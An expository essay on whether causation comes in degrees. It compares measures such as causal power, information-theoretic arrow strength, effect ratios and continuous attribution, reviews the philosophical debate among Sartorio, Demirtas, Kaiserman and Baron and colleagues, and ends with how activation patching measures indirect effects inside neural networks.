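Suppose a drug raises the frequency of headaches from 0 to 50 per cent in one group of patients, and from 50 to 75 per cent in another. The simple difference in frequency is 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Cheng's measure, causal power, is 0.5 in both, because half of the patients in the second group would have had a headache anyway, and the drug caused headaches in half of the rest. Causal power equals the probability of sufficiency when the cause never prevents the effect and nothing else influences both the cause and the effect.

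The philosopher Jan Sprenger prefers the difference P(E | C) − P(E | not C). One advantage of this measure is that it multiplies along a simple chain of yes-or-no events. If C raises the probability of X by 0.5 and X raises the probability of E by 0.4, then C raises the probability of E by 0.2. Cheng's measure does not generally multiply this way. In *Causal Explanations*, Borner (2023) defends Cheng's measure as a description of a cause's intrinsic power rather than its influence in a particular context.

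In the OR-like network, however, a1 has a causal power of 0.979 when a2 is on and 0.865 when a2 is off. Causal power stays constant when each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. The units in this network instead add their contributions to a logit, so neither has a fixed, intrinsic causal power.

### Information measures

Information theory offers another approach, which measures how much of the variation in an effect comes from a cause. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each arrow in a causal diagram as a wire. They cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values that have the same overall distribution as the cause but no connection to its actual value. If Y depends on X and Z, the strength of the arrow from X to Y is

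C(X→Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log [P(y | x, z) / Σx′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)]

One way to measure the strength of a causal arrow is to cut it and compare the system's behaviour before and after the cut. The comparison uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a vaccine, cutting the arrow means giving the same number of doses to people at random instead of to those who asked for one. The strength is how much this changes the pattern of infections.

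Janzing and colleagues designed the measure to detect influences that don't show up in averages. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1, and X and Z are each 1 half of the time. Switching X from 0 to 1 always changes Y but leaves its average the same, so the average effect of X is 0. Under their measure, however, the arrow from X to Y has a strength of 1 bit.

The strengths of individual arrows need not add up to their joint strength. In an error-correcting code, several bits copy the same message and a decoder takes a majority vote. Cutting any one arrow changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0, but cutting them all destroys 1 bit of information. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) warns against reading arrow strength as a contribution to the outcome, a reading that Janzing and colleagues had not intended.

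Arrow strength describes a system's general behaviour. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, developed an information measure for single occasions. It compares the probability of the actual effect when the candidate cause has its actual value with the probability when the candidate can have any value:

effect ratio = log2 [P(effect | candidate cause) / P(effect)]

The variables outside the candidate cause can take any value, and every combination has equal weight. If y is rounded to 0 or 1, the OR-like network outputs 1 in three of its four possible states and in every state with a1 on, so the effect ratio of a1 is log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The AND-like network outputs 1 in one of its four states and in half of the states with a1 on, so the effect ratio of a1 is 1 bit.

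Albantakis and colleagues also allow each effect only one actual cause, the strongest candidate. When both inputs to an AND gate are on, the cause is the pair of inputs, with a strength of 2 bits. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, the cause is one input or the other, and their account doesn't determine which. Halpern's 2015 definition gives the reverse, with the pair as the cause in the OR-like network and each unit as a cause in the AND-like one. A graded measure is therefore not enough to decide which things to call causes, because the answer also depends on the rule for choosing among candidates.

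### The scores side by side

| Measure of a1 | OR-like | AND-like |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect on y | 0.117 | 0.762 |
| Addition effect on y | 0.762 | 0.117 |
| Removal or addition effect on the logit | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley share of y | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Derivative times activation | 0.010 | 0.420 |
| Responsibility for y above 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability of necessity, a2 on | 0.117 | 0.865 |
| Causal power, a2 on | 0.979 | 0.865 |
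| Arrow strength, rounded output | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Effect ratio, rounded output | 0.415 bits | 1 bit |

The arrow strengths are calculated on the assumption that each unit is on half of the time, independently of the other. Measures related to necessity mostly give higher values for the AND-like network, while measures related to sufficiency give higher values for the OR-like one. This disagreement does not necessarily count against degrees of causation, because the measures may be measuring different things.

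### What the scores depend on

The choice of output scale can reverse the ranking of causes by strength. Besides y and the logit, researchers often use the natural logarithm of y, because language models are usually trained to maximise the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next word.

| Output scale | OR-like: removal | OR-like: addition | AND-like: removal | AND-like: addition |
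|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.117 |
| Logarithm of y | 0.124 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 3.876 |
| Logit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the AND-like network, removing a1 has a larger effect on y than adding it does, but a smaller effect on the logarithm of y. Adding a1 raises y from 0.002 to 0.119, which is a small change in probability but multiplies y by 48. Someone who cares how often the program answers "yes" should use y. The logit is more informative about how the network combines its units, at least when the units feed directly into the logit, as they do here.

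Most of the measures also need a reference value. A popular choice is a unit's average activation, but this can give very different scores to units that do the same thing. Suppose that in the AND-like network a1 averages 0.9 and a2 averages 0.1, and both are now at 1 with the same weight. Setting a1 to its average lowers y by 0.049, while doing the same to a2 lowers it by 0.713. The unusually active unit gets a much higher score, much as people pick out abnormal events as causes in Halpern and Hitchcock's account.

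Comparing a variable's actual value with every alternative avoids relying on a single reference value. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, did this for a simulated robot that sometimes spilled what it poured. They used the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition of actual cause, under which a variable having the value x rather than x′ caused the spill if x made spilling more likely than x′ would have. They plotted the probability of spilling for every alternative x′, which shows which alternatives make x a cause and how much each would have lowered that probability. For the robot's next attempt, they chose the nearest alternative that brought the probability of spilling below a set limit.

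Arrow strength needs no reference value, but it depends on how often each input occurs. If each unit is on 90 per cent of the time and the output is rounded, the strength of the arrow from a1 is 0.047 bits in the OR-like network and 0.422 bits in the AND-like one. If each unit is on 10 per cent of the time, these figures swap. Arrow strength is therefore a property of a network together with how often its inputs occur. Albantakis and colleagues avoid this dependence by giving every state equal weight, but this means that states that never occur count as much as common ones.

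Derivatives depend on the scale used to measure a variable. In a network with rectified linear units, which replace negative sums with zero, this scale can be changed without affecting the network's outputs. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c makes its activation c times as large for every input, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. The derivative of the output with respect to the activation is then also divided by c. With c = 10, a1 in the AND-like network has an activation of 10, an outgoing weight of 0.4 and a derivative of 0.042 instead of 0.420. Ranking units by their raw derivatives is therefore a mistake, because rescaling can change the ranking without changing what the network computes.

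Derivative times activation is still 0.420 because the factors of c cancel. The removal effect is also unchanged, because zero is still zero after rescaling. Any other reference value, or a range of alterations like those in Lewis's theory, must be rescaled along with the unit. For example, a range of 0.9 to 1.1 becomes 9 to 11.

Moving the zero point has the opposite effect. If an analyst records a1 as a1 + 1, much like converting degrees Celsius to kelvins, the derivative stays at 0.420 but derivative times activation doubles to 0.840. The product is therefore meaningful only if zero is a sensible reference value. It usually is for a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero when inactive, but may not be for a unit whose activation normally varies around 5.

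### Extending discrete measures to continuous systems

Albantakis and colleagues define their measure only for systems with discrete states, which is why the example networks needed rounded outputs. Chockler and Halpern's measure allows variables with many values, but the effect must be a yes-or-no event. Arrow strength can apply to continuous variables if there is some noise. For example, if Y is αX plus independent noise and both have bell-shaped (normal) distributions, the strength is

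½ log [1 + α² Var(X) / Var(noise)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the strength grows without limit, however small α is. A deterministic network has no noise, so an arrow between continuous activations can have infinite strength.

Discrete inputs avoid the infinity, but information still measures how reliably someone could tell two outcomes apart, not how far apart they are. If a1 and a2 are each on half the time and the effect is the exact value of y, the arrow from a1 has a strength of 1 bit in both example networks. It would still be 1 bit if a1's weight were one millionth, because anyone who knew a2 and the exact value of y could work out whether a1 was on.

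Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, deal with this by adding errors deliberately. They start from effective information, which measures how much the effects of different interventions differ from the average effect of all of them:

EI = average over x of D[p(y | do(x)) ‖ average over x′ of p(y | do(x′))]

Here do(x) means setting the cause to x by intervention, and D is relative entropy. Their example is a dimmer switch. A person can set the dial only to within an error δ, and can judge the brightness only to within an error ε. If f is the brightness at each setting θ between 0 and 1, and the errors are small, then

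EI ≈ −½ ∫ log [2πe((ε / f′(θ))² + δ²)] dθ

For a dimmer whose brightness rises evenly, errors of 0.03 give about 2.5 bits of effective information, enough to distinguish five or six settings. Halving both errors always adds 1 bit, so the total has no upper limit. When the errors are large, an on-off switch has more effective information than the dimmer, because the dimmer's intermediate settings are hard to tell apart. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) also notes that a continuous system can have the advantage when noise is low.

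Chvykov and Hoel's approach also has a local version, which compares how easily someone can distinguish nearby interventions with how easily they can distinguish the effects. For one variable, the comparison depends only on f′δ/ε, where δ is the smallest reliable adjustment to the variable, f′δ is the resulting change in output, and ε is the error in measuring the output. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, this ratio is 4.2 for a1 in the AND-like network and 0.1 in the OR-like one. Rescaling a unit by c multiplies δ by c and divides the derivative by c, so the ratio doesn't change. Unlike derivative times activation, it also doesn't change when the zero point moves.

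This measure is difficult to apply because someone has to choose the errors. A person turning a dimmer has a natural margin of error, but software can set an activation almost exactly. An analyst could use the activation's normal variation as δ and the smallest change in output that matters as ε. The measure would then be usable for a network, but the score would depend on the choice of inputs and on a judgement about what matters.

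### Attributing continuous outcomes

Statisticians face a related problem when they ask what caused one patient's high blood pressure. Most methods for such questions first turn the outcome into a yes-or-no variable, such as whether blood pressure is above 140. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution Analysis for Continuous Outcomes*, argue that this can lose information or bias the conclusions. Their main measure keeps the outcome continuous:

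posterior total causal effect of Xk = E(Y with Xk = 1 − Y with Xk = 0 | x, ℰ)

This measure is the expected difference that cause Xk makes to the outcome Y among people with the same observed risk factors x and the same evidence ℰ about the outcome, such as blood pressure above 140. Unlike an ordinary average effect, it takes into account what happened to the patient.

They tested the method on simulated patients with five possible risk factors. For a patient with all five and blood pressure above 140, they compared their results with those of an earlier method that uses only the yes-or-no outcome.

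| Risk factor | Effect on the probability of exceeding 140 | Effect on blood pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.722 | 17.0 |
| No exercise | 0.344 | 10.6 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.207 | 4.6 |
| Heartburn | 0 | 0 |
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 |

Both methods rank the risk factors in the same order, so the example is weak evidence that a cutoff biases conclusions. The cutoff does lose information about the size of the effects. Heart disease appears to matter 2.1 times as much as lack of exercise when the outcome is yes-or-no, but only 1.6 times as much when it is continuous. The loss could be more serious for a patient whose blood pressure is 180. A risk factor that accounts for 35 points would get no credit, because the patient would still be above 140 without it.

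The continuous method also divides the effect of not exercising into 3.8 points that are direct and 6.8 that come through later risk factors. The five effects add up to about 32 points, but Luo and colleagues estimate that regular exercise and no heart disease would together have lowered blood pressure by only about 18. The effects are not shares of the total because diet and exercise act partly through heart disease, so adding them up counts the same points more than once.

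Other researchers have extended the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables*, cover continuous causes as well as continuous outcomes. Chaoge and colleagues, who also object that results can depend on how an analyst divides an outcome into categories, define a general probability of necessity with two thresholds:

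P(Y(0) < c0 | Z = 1, Y ≥ c1)

With c1 = 160 and c0 = 140, for example, this measure is the chance that a patient's blood pressure, now at least 160, would have been below 140 without the cause. The gap between the thresholds sets a minimum size for the effect. But the thresholds are still cutoffs, and in a deterministic network with a known input the probability is always 0 or 1, so the answer is all-or-nothing again. If c1 is 0.8 and c0 is 0.5, the probability is 1 for a1 in the AND-like network and 0 for a1 in the OR-like one. Work on discrete outcomes also continues. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) assumes that every variable has finitely many values, and has the analyst assign a numerical score to each outcome.

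This statistical work is difficult largely because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a risk factor. Luo and colleagues have to assume, among other things, that patients would keep their rank, so that whoever has the highest blood pressure among those who exercise would also have had the highest among those who do not. Chaoge and colleagues avoid some assumptions of this kind, but can then usually give only a range for the probability.

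An experimenter with a neural network needs none of these assumptions, because they can run the network again to get the missing outcome. For a known input, Luo and colleagues' measure reduces to the removal effect. Their method needs no cutoff on the output, but it covers only yes-or-no causes, and they leave continuous causes to future work. It therefore doesn't help an analyst choose a reference value for an activation.

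## Does causation itself come in degrees?

The measures described so far assign numbers to causes, but philosophers disagree about whether token causation itself has degrees. Degrees of type causation are less controversial. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue against degrees of token causation but find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity across a population. By the same standard, a researcher can safely rank a network's units by their average effect over thousands of prompts. The harder question is whether, for a single answer, one activation can be more of a cause than another.

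### The case for degrees

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that it is hard to make sense of questions about which cause mattered more without degrees of causation. Historians ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism, and people who are often late for work wonder whether to blame the traffic or their driving. The answers also affect what people do, since someone who is often late might move house if traffic is the main cause, or take lessons if they drive badly. Demirtas's claim is about how causes of the same effect compare. If Suzy and Billy both made an office party fun, Suzy may have mattered twice as much as Billy, but it does not follow that the party was "more caused" than some other party.

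Many philosophers assume that causation cannot come in degrees because something either is or is not a cause. Demirtas replies that this is only a point of logic. A belief either is or is not justified, yet one belief can be more justified than another. The main theories of causation also leave room for degrees. If causes transfer energy to their effects, one cause can transfer more than another. If causes raise the probability of their effects, a heavy rainstorm can raise the probability of a car accident more than a driver's slightly outdated glasses do.

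For theories based on counterfactual dependence, Demirtas imagines that Suzy and Billy have to pick 1,000 apples. Suzy picks 600 and Billy 400, so a larger part of the outcome depends on Suzy. This example supports degrees of causation less than it seems to, because we can describe it using "caused" in an all-or-nothing sense by saying that Suzy caused 600 apples to be in the baskets and Billy caused 400 to be there. The same is true of Demirtas's example of two people who fill a ten-gallon tank, one with seven gallons of water and the other with three.

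### All-or-nothing causing, graded contributions

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, separates three things that "more of a cause" can mean:

- **Causing a larger part of the effect.** Two companies break their contracts with someone, who loses £100 from one and £400 from the other.
- **Making a larger difference.** Suppose that without rigid mobilisation schedules the First World War would have been shorter, but that without imperialism there would have been no war at all. Imperialism then made the larger difference.
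- **Contributing more to the causing of an effect.** A committee's chair has two votes and its three other members have one each. They unanimously vote not to replace some old equipment, which later injures an employee.

The injury in the committee example doesn't divide into parts, and no member made a difference to it, because the motion would have passed without any one of them. Kaiserman still thinks the chair contributed more.

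His explanation is that causes usually act together. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together and neither surrounds it alone. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but if she has longer arms, she contributed more to surrounding it. Likewise, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can cause a crash together. On this view, causation is all-or-nothing, but some causes contribute more to an effect than others.

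Kaiserman measures each cause's contribution by how close it came to producing the effect alone, compared with the other causes in its group. In the committee, the chair and any one other member have enough votes to pass the motion. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, the chair's contribution within such a pair is 0.58 and the other member's is 0.42. The three ordinary members could also pass the motion together, in which case each contributes a third.

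When the effect is y being above 0.5, this measure gives each unit a higher degree of causation in the OR-like example network than in the AND-like one. In the OR-like network, either unit is enough for the effect, so the effect has two separate causings and each unit contributes everything to its own. In the AND-like network, the units cause the effect together and contribute half each.

Kaiserman's evidence that causation is all-or-nothing is partly grammatical. "The drunkenness caused the crash a lot" sounds wrong, whereas "contributed a lot to the causing of the crash" does not. This evidence is fairly weak, since "more of a cause" is ordinary English too. The idea that causes act as groups has some independent support from psychology. *Plural Causes* reports that people's judgements about several causes taken together cannot be derived from the strength of each cause.

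The shares also depend on which causes someone counts. Kaiserman notes that drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to a crash if the rain is the only other cause considered, but much less if the design of the tyres and the slope of the road are considered too.

### Two assassins and two networks

Carolina Sartorio's objection to degrees of causation comes from the ethics of war. Some philosophers argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, replies that causal contributions do not have degrees, so civilian immunity needs another justification.

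Sartorio compares two cases. In the first, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. In the second, two assassins again fire together, but the victim dies only because both bullets hit. Each assassin in the first case came closer to providing a sufficient condition for the death, and each assassin in the second came closer to providing a necessary one. Both standards seem reasonable ways to measure how much someone contributed. A lone killer seems to contribute more than someone whose bullet kills only with the help of a falling boulder, which supports sufficiency. A lone killer also seems to contribute more than one member of a large firing party, which supports necessity. When the standards conflict, Sartorio writes, "Here I am at a loss about what to say" (quoted in Demirtas). She concludes that causation only appears to come in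 degrees.

The example networks have the same structure, so a1 has the larger removal effect on y in the AND-like network and the larger addition effect in the OR-like network.

This is a comparison between two networks. Within either network the units are tied, and two causes measured in this way can never be ranked in opposite orders within a single case:

removal(a1) − removal(a2) = f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) = addition(a1) − addition(a2)

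The standards of sufficiency and necessity can conflict within one case only if it has at least three causes. Sartorio's summary of her argument, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, gives the example of a dish made with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have worked. There is less cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans contribute more by sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more by necessity.

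A network can reproduce this pattern. Suppose three units u, v and w are all at 1, and the logit is 4 × max(u, v) + 3w − 2. Units u and v can replace each other, like two kinds of beans, but nothing can replace w.

| Unit | Removal effect on y | Addition effect on y | Removal effect on the logit | Addition effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.762 | 0 | 4 |
| w | 0.113 | 0.612 | 3 | 3 |

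In the original two networks, the conflict disappears on the logit scale. Here it remains on both scales, so Sartorio's puzzle does not come only from the choice of scale.

Demirtas replies that conflicting standards rarely show that something is an illusion. Utilitarians and followers of Kant disagree about which actions are right, yet hardly anyone concludes that nothing is right. However, the two moral theories are rival answers to one question, so at most one can be correct, whereas the numbers for necessity and sufficiency measure two different facts about the same network, and both are correct.

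A defender of degrees could instead choose between the standards. One argument for sufficiency is that a cause becomes less necessary whenever another is added. If the OR-like network has a third active unit with a weight of 4, removing a1 lowers y by only 0.002, even though what a1 can do alone is unchanged. Similarly, if several companies each dumped enough poison in a river to kill its fish, it would be odd to blame one company less because another had done the same. But the choice of standard seems to depend on the purpose, since an engineer who wants to know whether disabling a1 would change the output needs the removal effect.

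Joshua Goh argues in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023) that Sartorio has not shown the appearance to be an illusion. If Clement drinks both moonshine and light beer, it seems sensible to say that the moonshine was more of a cause of his drunkenness. Goh contends that Sartorio's explanations do not cover most cases in which causation seems graded. They might cover this one, because the moonshine presumably put more alcohol in his blood. Goh also defends what Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, call the "incommensurable" approach, which does not require different standards for comparing causes to agree. Canada is bigger than India by area and smaller by population, but this does not show that countries lack sizes. Sartorio could fairly reply that "more of a cause", like "bigger", is incomplete until someone says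 in what respect.

### How much of the effect someone caused

Baron and colleagues concentrate on what they call the Practice Argument. It holds that causation comes in degrees because courts, scientists and ordinary people reasonably compare causes, and these comparisons would be unreasonable if causation had no degrees. Baron and colleagues accept that the comparisons are reasonable but deny that they require degrees of causation.

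Baron and colleagues start with an example of Sartorio's in which three people each pour ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid pollutes the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and only one drop of Z's remains. X seems more to blame for the pollution than Z. One explanation is that X was more of a cause of the pollution. Another is that X caused more of the pollution, in which case the amount of pollution comes in degrees but causation is all-or-nothing. Baron and colleagues claim only that the second explanation is at least as good as the first.

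A harder case is a bankruptcy in which X lost the company $1 million through mild negligence and Y lost it $100,000 through gross negligence. If Y deserves more blame, the reason could be Y's greater negligence, since it cannot be the amount lost. A death is harder still, because nobody causes more of a death than someone else. Baron and colleagues suggest looking for whatever makes one killer seem more of a cause, such as having planned more of the killing or made the death more likely.

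They generalize these cases into a strategy, "cutting out the middleman". Suppose someone says that X is more responsible because X was more of a cause, and that X was more of a cause because X's action made the outcome more probable. The difference in probability can explain the difference in responsibility directly, so degrees of causation add nothing to the explanation.

One objection is that the same strategy would eliminate causation altogether. If causation is counterfactual dependence, people could talk about dependence and never mention causes. Baron and colleagues accept that the strategy shows only that people can do without degrees of causation, not that they should.

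They give up degrees of causation because they think no single quantity deserves the name. They imagine a paper for which author A had the idea but did little work, B put in the most hours on routine tasks such as the bibliography, and C wrote most of the words. All these facts matter when deciding whom to thank and who should do the revisions. Calling one of them "the degree of causation" would wrongly suggest that it matters more than the others.

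Kaiserman, in later work that Baron and colleagues quote, accepts that "more of a cause" can refer to several measures, none better than the rest. Baron and colleagues reply that someone with a single theory of causation must then explain why all these measures are degrees of *causation*. If causation is a matter of making a difference, for instance, why should closeness to sufficiency be a degree of it? Someone could avoid the question by accepting a separate kind of causation for each measure, but few philosophers would accept so many kinds. This is a good objection to calling every useful number a degree of causation, but it is less effective against a theory like Lewis's, in which the grading comes from influence itself. Baron and colleagues do not object to a theory that happens to imply degrees, and deny only that this is a point in its favour.

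### Combining the dimensions

One could also try to combine the measures into an overall degree of causation. Baron and colleagues argue that this is impossible, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The difficulty is easy to see if the three authors' full rankings are as follows:

| Dimension | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A | B | C |
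| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

Suppose that the author who comes out ahead on most dimensions contributed more overall. A then beats B on ideas and words, B beats C on ideas and hours, and C beats A on hours and words. The result is a circle and not a ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, every method of combining rankings either fails to produce a proper ranking or breaks at least one of four conditions. Baron and colleagues apply them to causes:

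- The method works for every possible pattern of rankings.
- If one cause is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two causes depends only on how those two compare on each dimension, and not on any third cause.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

They argue that degrees of causation must produce one complete ranking of an effect's causes. But being more of a cause, like being healthier, has many dimensions, and they argue that no method of combining these dimensions can meet the four conditions. They conclude that there are no degrees of causation.

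Sartorio's examples make it hard to dispute that causation has many dimensions. It is less clear that the conditions of Arrow's theorem hold, because not every pattern of rankings is possible in every system. When units feed directly into a logit with positive weights and each goes from 0 to 1, the unit with the largest weight always ranks first on both removal and addition, so the two dimensions cannot conflict and are trivial to combine. Baron and colleagues point out that versions of Arrow's theorem hold for narrower sets of patterns too, but this does not help their argument when the dimensions always agree.

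Arrow's theorem also assumes that only the order on each dimension is available, not the size of the gaps. This assumption is natural when comparing coauthors' contributions to a paper, because hours and words have no common unit. Removal and addition effects do have a common unit, and their average meets all four conditions if the third allows the ranking to depend on effect sizes. An overall ranking is therefore possible, but it depends on the choice of scale and on the decision to weight removal and addition equally. In the network with units u, v and w, for example, the average effect on y is 0.381 for u and 0.362 for w, so u ranks first, but on the logit scale the averages are 2 for u and 3 for w, which reverses the order.

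The weakest step is the requirement that degrees of causation give one complete ranking. Baron and colleagues base this requirement on responsibility. They argue that a court must know who is most responsible overall to decide who deserves the greatest punishment, so degrees of causation must supply an overall ranking. But defenders of degrees need not use them to rank responsibility. Demirtas describes ten teenagers who push a boulder off a trapped climber, each doing all they can. The strongest may be more of a cause of the rescue without deserving more praise, because praise is proportional to causal contribution only if some further principle makes it so.

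Baron and colleagues weaken their own demand for a single overall ranking when they discuss whether Arrow's theorem would also rule out degrees of responsibility. They answer that people do not usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. If responsibility can have degrees without such a ranking, it is unclear why causation cannot. Their comparison with health raises the same doubt. One patient may have better lungs and another better blood pressure, with no fact about who is healthier overall, yet some people are plainly healthier than others. Their argument therefore succeeds against a single, all-purpose degree of causation, but not against partial or purpose-specific degrees.

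### Useful without being unique

Illari and colleagues reject the demand for uniqueness outright. They take no position on the metaphysics but argue that degrees of token causation are useful, mainly because most sciences have too many causes. For example, a well-known map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 causal links. A list of everything that contributed to one person's low blood glucose would be similarly unhelpful for preventing a recurrence.

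Samantha Kleinberg and Christopher Merck worked on separate measures of how much a meal or exercise changed the probability, timing and severity of an episode of low blood glucose. A patient can use whichever measure matters to them without combining the three. In another study, Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh found that people in 16 domains made better decisions when they received only the causal information relevant to the choice. With the most complex causal models, they did no better than with no information.

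Illari and colleagues also agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. This removes the main reason for requiring a single ranking. But their examples do not rebut the argument about the middleman. A patient who knows how far exercise raises the probability of low glucose has the useful information, whether or not anyone calls it a degree of causation. Baron and colleagues accept that such quantities exist and are useful, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what to call them.

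### What people mean by "more of a cause"

If ordinary people think of causation as graded, that might be some reason to describe it that way. Baron and colleagues doubt that people think this way, and suggest that someone who gives something a middling rating as a cause may just be unsure whether it was one. Illari and colleagues disagree, but both sides cite the same experiments, by Kevin O'Neill and colleagues in *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022).

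O'Neill's team began by reanalysing four earlier studies in which people watched video clips or read short stories and rated causes on a scale. Most ratings were close to "not a cause" or "completely a cause", but some were in between. An earlier poster on the reanalysis, *Are causal judgments graded?*, by O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, describes three clusters of ratings, at the two ends and in the middle. Rounding every rating to one of three values preserved between 92 and 95 per cent of the variation. Dividing evenly spread ratings into thirds would preserve about 89 per cent, so this result is not strong evidence that people think in categories.

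Experiment 1 in the 2022 paper tested whether middling ratings reflect uncertainty. People tended to give middling ratings when they were unconfident and to choose the ends of the scale when confident. Baron and colleagues cite this result.

Experiment 2 tested whether people also regard some causes as weaker than others. According to Illari and colleagues, participants read stories about businesses that dumped waste. The stories varied in the number of businesses and in whether one was enough to cause contamination or several were needed. When there were more businesses, participants gave each one a lower causal rating but were no less confident. Some participants were 100 per cent confident that a business was a weak cause. O'Neill's team concluded that confidence explained some of the variation but did not explain away the effects of the number of causes, how they combined, or how normal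 they were. Baron and colleagues therefore leave out the half of the evidence that counts against them.

The ratings are also systematic. Illari and colleagues describe a game in which a player must roll a six and toss heads to win. People rate the six, the less probable event, as more of a cause than the heads. But if either event is enough to win and both happen, people give the more probable event the higher rating. Uncertainty about what caused the win cannot easily explain this reversal.

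These findings make it likely that people grade causes, but they do not show what people are grading. A participant asked to what extent one of five businesses caused contamination might be estimating its share of the waste, which is an amount caused rather than a degree of causation. The graded answers could also come from the way people think. *Modeling confidence in causal judgments* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2024) describes several recent theories, which propose that people imagine a random sample of alternatives and calculate a graded strength from it. People could reach graded answers this way even if the relation they are judging is all-or-nothing.

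### What a share of the logits describes

In both example networks, a1 supplied 4 of the 8 logits, much as Suzy picked 600 of the 1,000 apples. These amounts are shares of the effect, so someone who thinks causation is all-or-nothing can accept them. If a2's weight were 6 instead of 4, a2 would have caused more of the rise in the logit, but this alone would not make it more of a cause.

Some effects can't be divided this way. Suppose a1 and a2 feed a hidden unit h = max(0, 2a1 + a2 − 2), and the logit is 8h − 4. The logit is 4 when both units are on and −4 otherwise, so neither unit produces any of the rise by itself. Each is a but-for cause of the whole rise, and the two units have equal removal effects and equal addition effects. Because a1 has the larger weight, it contributes more to the sum 2a1 + a2 inside h, supplying 2 of the total of 3, but this doesn't make it more of a cause of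 the rise in the logit. As with the force each teenager puts on the boulder, the effect that can be divided is an intermediate one.

Claims about degrees of causation can also be ambiguous when a trained network's behaviour is yes-or-no. If a language model refuses a request, saying that one activation was "60 per cent of the cause" could mean that it contributed 60 per cent of the rise in some logit, or that removing it would lower the probability of refusing by 60 percentage points. Both quantities are measurable, and their values can be very different. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the specific quantity they measured instead of a share of the cause.

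Better measurements would not settle the philosophical dispute, because all sides could agree about every activation, every logit and the result of every possible intervention. Demirtas could still describe a unit with a larger effect as more of a cause, Kaiserman could say that it contributed more to a causing, and Baron and colleagues could say that it caused more of the effect.

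## How effects are measured inside neural networks

When interpretability researchers say that a component causes a behaviour, they have usually measured its indirect effect, which is how much the network's output changes when they replace the component's activation and let everything after it respond. A component can be a single unit, a layer of units or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another). Indirect effects can be any size, so in practice the field has been measuring causation by degree for years.

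### Patching one activation

Mueller explains activation patching with two prompts that differ by one letter. After "The manager", a language model should favour "is", and after "The managers" it should favour "are". A convenient output score is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". To measure the effect of one component, an experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
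2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the score.
3. Run the model on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

The result is called the indirect effect because the component is an intermediate step between the prompt and the output. Suppose the score is 3 for "The manager" and −3 for "The managers", and patching one attention head lowers it from 3 to 1. The head's indirect effect is −2, a third of the difference between the two prompts' scores. The model still ranks "is" higher, so the head would not count as a cause of that ranking under a but-for test.

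The second prompt supplies the reference value, so different second prompts can reveal different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal the components that handle the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt reveal those that register the language. By the same logic, "The managers" cannot reveal the components that lead the model to expect a verb, because those components do much the same thing on both prompts.

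### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

A clean prompt elicits the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt is an altered version of the clean one. The four steps put a corrupted activation into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Noising tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the behaviour, and so measures the removal effect. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and so measures the addition effect. Both use the corrupted activation as the reference value.

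Noising therefore works better when an output needs both of two components, and denoising works better when either is enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reverses these pairings in a figure caption, which associates noising (putting corrupted activations into a clean run) with sufficiency and OR logic, and denoising with necessity and AND logic. The example networks support Heimersheim and Nanda's version, since noising has the smaller effect in the OR-like network.

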